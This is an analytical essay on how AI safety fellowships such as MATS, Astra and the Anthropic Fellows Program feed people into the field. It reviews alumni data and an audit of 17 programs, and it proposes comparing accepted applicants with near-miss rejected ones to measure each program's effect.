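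Sara Price went through MATS and now leads Alignment Training at Anthropic. Price is one of the nine people on both Anthropic's and MATS's mentor lists. Kidd has named Price as an example of someone MATS helped into a job they would not otherwise have got. Another alumnus told MATS in the 2024 survey that they were about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, on his team at Anthropic.

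A MATS fellow can reach Anthropic without applying to its fellowship. MATS says that fellows in its Anthropic stream frequently get funding and mentorship after the main program to finish their projects, and often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. It also says that, across all its streams, more than 80% of fellows who apply for the 6-to-12-month extension get it. By the end of the extension, an Anthropic mentor may have worked with a fellow for more than a year, longer than Anthropic has to assess someone in its own fellowship.

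Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join the organizations that take part in the program, and offers to connect the others with employers in its network. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during Astra and then got a job at Redwood. Bhatt now runs a team there and is also an Astra mentor.

These careers show that the connections exist, but not how common they are. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best figures on movement between programs. It is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

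The programs come at different points in this sequence. Among ERA fellows, 9.5% had done an earlier fellowship and 20.2% did another one later. Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after. Clay found 13 direct moves in either direction between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp (a part-time research program) and seven between MATS and ARENA.

Clay concludes that most fellows come from outside the established sequence of programs. If that is right, even the EA-founded fellowships mainly admit people who haven't done one before, and a company's fellowship wouldn't be unusual just because most of its fellows were first-timers. But LinkedIn profiles can leave out earlier training, so the 15.1% for MATS is best treated as a minimum. Clay also estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni.

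None of the nine fellowships is run by a company, so the data can't show how many people go from MATS or ARENA to the Anthropic fellowship. Adding Anthropic's fellows to the dataset would be fairly easy and would give the first direct comparison.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, but told a reader that the estimate used no formal definition and was made partly by eye. Clay wrote in a reply on the post that about 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. The true share may be higher because some profiles are incomplete.

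### The audit of 17 programs

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, reviewed what 17 talent programs had published about their results. The programs included MATS, Astra, ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program, but not OpenAI's fellowship, which is too new to have results. Thomas-Walters used AI for the initial search, then checked each figure against the program's own page.

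None of the 17 programs had published a comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants or any other group. None had set its measures of success before a cohort started. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants.

The audit covers only published evidence. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never released the results. Outsiders therefore can't judge the quality of those studies. Thomas-Walters had asked for public evidence partly so that programs could learn from one another, which they can't do from private reports. ML4Good, a training program outside the audit, responded by publishing its own assessment and said it would try to follow up applicants rejected from its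 next cohort.

Participants' own estimates of a program's effect are weak evidence. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS combined the two answers, although someone who says "possibly" may think they would quite likely have published anyway. People also find it hard to judge what they would have done without the program.

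Thomas-Walters pointed out that 30% of alumni in the same survey said they would have joined MATS without pay. People that motivated might well have found their own way into the field, in which case MATS would be good at picking them but wouldn't have changed much. This is a reasonable suspicion, but motivation alone doesn't get anyone a mentor, and some of them might have spent a year working alone on a poor project.

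Hiring a fellow adds a person to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The second condition has become harder to meet. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek's review of the evidence on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs this year. That would equal at least half of the field's full-time workforce, by Kidd's estimate. Żurek thinks the main shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Employers probably have several good candidates for a junior research job, so a fellowship may affect who gets the job more than whether it is filled.

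### Comparing fellows with near-misses

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing the people a program only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Application scores are a rough guide to ability, so people just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able. If the accepted ones do much better afterwards, the fellowship is the likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used it in 2018 to study grants for early-career scientists.

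Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone who gets 70 or more. Twenty fellows scored between 70 and 72, and 20 rejected applicants scored between 67 and 69. Eighteen months after the decision, 14 of the fellows and 10 of the rejected applicants work full-time in AI safety.

The program could advertise a placement rate of 70% for these fellows, but its estimated effect is 20 percentage points, because 50% of nearly identical people found jobs in the field without it. That is 4 fellows out of 20. On this estimate, the other 10 fellows with jobs in the field would have found one anyway.

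With so few people, that estimate has a margin of error of about 30 points in either direction, so the program might have raised the rate by 50 points or lowered it slightly. Including applicants with scores further from the cutoff would add people but make the two groups less alike. Ten programs of the same size could instead combine their results, which would give 200 people on each side and reduce the margin of error to about 9 points. Scores from different programs aren't comparable, so the study would have to measure the gap around each program's own cutoff and then average the gaps. That average could not show whether, say, LASR Labs did better than ERA.

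The study wouldn't need another survey, because the programs already have the scores, and LinkedIn profiles and published papers show what many applicants did next. But applicants gave their information for a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a program would need their consent or a documented legal justification to use it, and should remove names before the analysis.

MATS would be harder to study than the example because the central score only decides which applicants reach the mentors, who make the final choice. According to the unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, mentors almost never ranked applicants who had barely passed the scoring stage. Comparing those applicants with the ones who barely failed would therefore include hardly any fellows. The people on the waitlist, whom mentors had already approved, are a better comparison group.

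Some rejected applicants also get into a fellowship later. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times, and someone it turns down may join Astra instead. If the study counts these people as never having done a fellowship, it will understate how useful the program was. It should therefore record every fellowship that rejected applicants later do.

### Replies to the proposal

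Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't expect every hire to depend on the program. This is a fair correction to how people usually judge these programs. If fellows find jobs after 6 months and similar applicants after 14, a check at 18 months would show no difference in employment, even though the program had saved each fellow 8 months.

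Thomas-Walters answered that a study could also measure speed, because the date of a person's first job is easy to observe and researchers could compare how long each group took. The existing evidence that fellowships speed people up is limited. In the 2024 survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. These are again participants' own guesses, and they concern papers, not jobs.

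A commenter with experience of global health research suggested that MATS admit some good applicants at random. Kidd replied that mentors wouldn't accept this and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to arrive. A trial could be limited to applicants whom mentors had already approved, but a mentor with a clear favorite might still refuse to take part, so Kidd's worry about losing scarce mentors is reasonable.

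That objection doesn't apply to the near-miss comparison, as Thomas-Walters noted, because the study wouldn't change who is admitted. It also wouldn't require waiting for results, since the people MATS turned down for summer 2024 are already more than two years into what they did next.

Other commenters argued that a fellowship helps employers even if it changes nobody's career, because it identifies good candidates. A nonprofit with four staff can't give coding tests to 500 people, but it can consider people MATS has already tested and supervised. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The 2025 MATS survey partly supports this argument. When alumni said how the program had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé and 21 a mentor's reference, though 32 mentioned better skills.

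The near-miss comparison is harder to interpret if employers use fellowships to screen applicants. If an employer with one vacancy chooses someone because they have MATS on their résumé, over an equally good applicant who narrowly missed a place, the gap in outcomes between the two groups grows but the field gains nobody. A large gap would show that fellowships help the people who do them. To find out whether fellowships enlarge the field, researchers would also need to ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

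Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good made a more basic objection, that a study of people near the cutoff would leave out the top participants. By their rough estimate, the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Both could be right about different people. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. If so, that one outcome may matter more than a dozen ordinary placements, and a near-miss study would not capture it. Thomas-Walters accepts that the method can't show whether a program should exist. It is better suited to deciding whether to fund 70 places instead of 60, since the extra 10 would go to people near the cutoff.

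### Whether the companies add anyone

The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to judge whether these fellowships are separate from the effective altruist pipelines. Anthropic may have hired around 70 of its fellows, or 35%, but that figure doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. Most of them could be physicists and security engineers who would have stayed in their old jobs, or people who would have gone through MATS and joined Anthropic a few months later.

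Following up the applicants Anthropic narrowly rejected would help to show whether its fellowship brings additional people into AI safety. Suppose the company checked on 40 of them after 18 months. If 25 had since done MATS or Astra and were working in AI safety, the company would mostly be choosing from people whom the older pipelines could also bring in. If 25 were still in physics or ordinary software jobs, the fellowship would probably be adding people whom those pipelines don't reach, particularly if most accepted fellows with similar scores had moved into safety.

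Anthropic could make this comparison without any mentor's consent and without changing how it selects people. It would need the scores and contact details from past rounds, some of which Constellation probably holds. Until a company publishes such a comparison, outsiders can't tell whether its fellowship brings new people into AI safety or hires people who were already entering the field.
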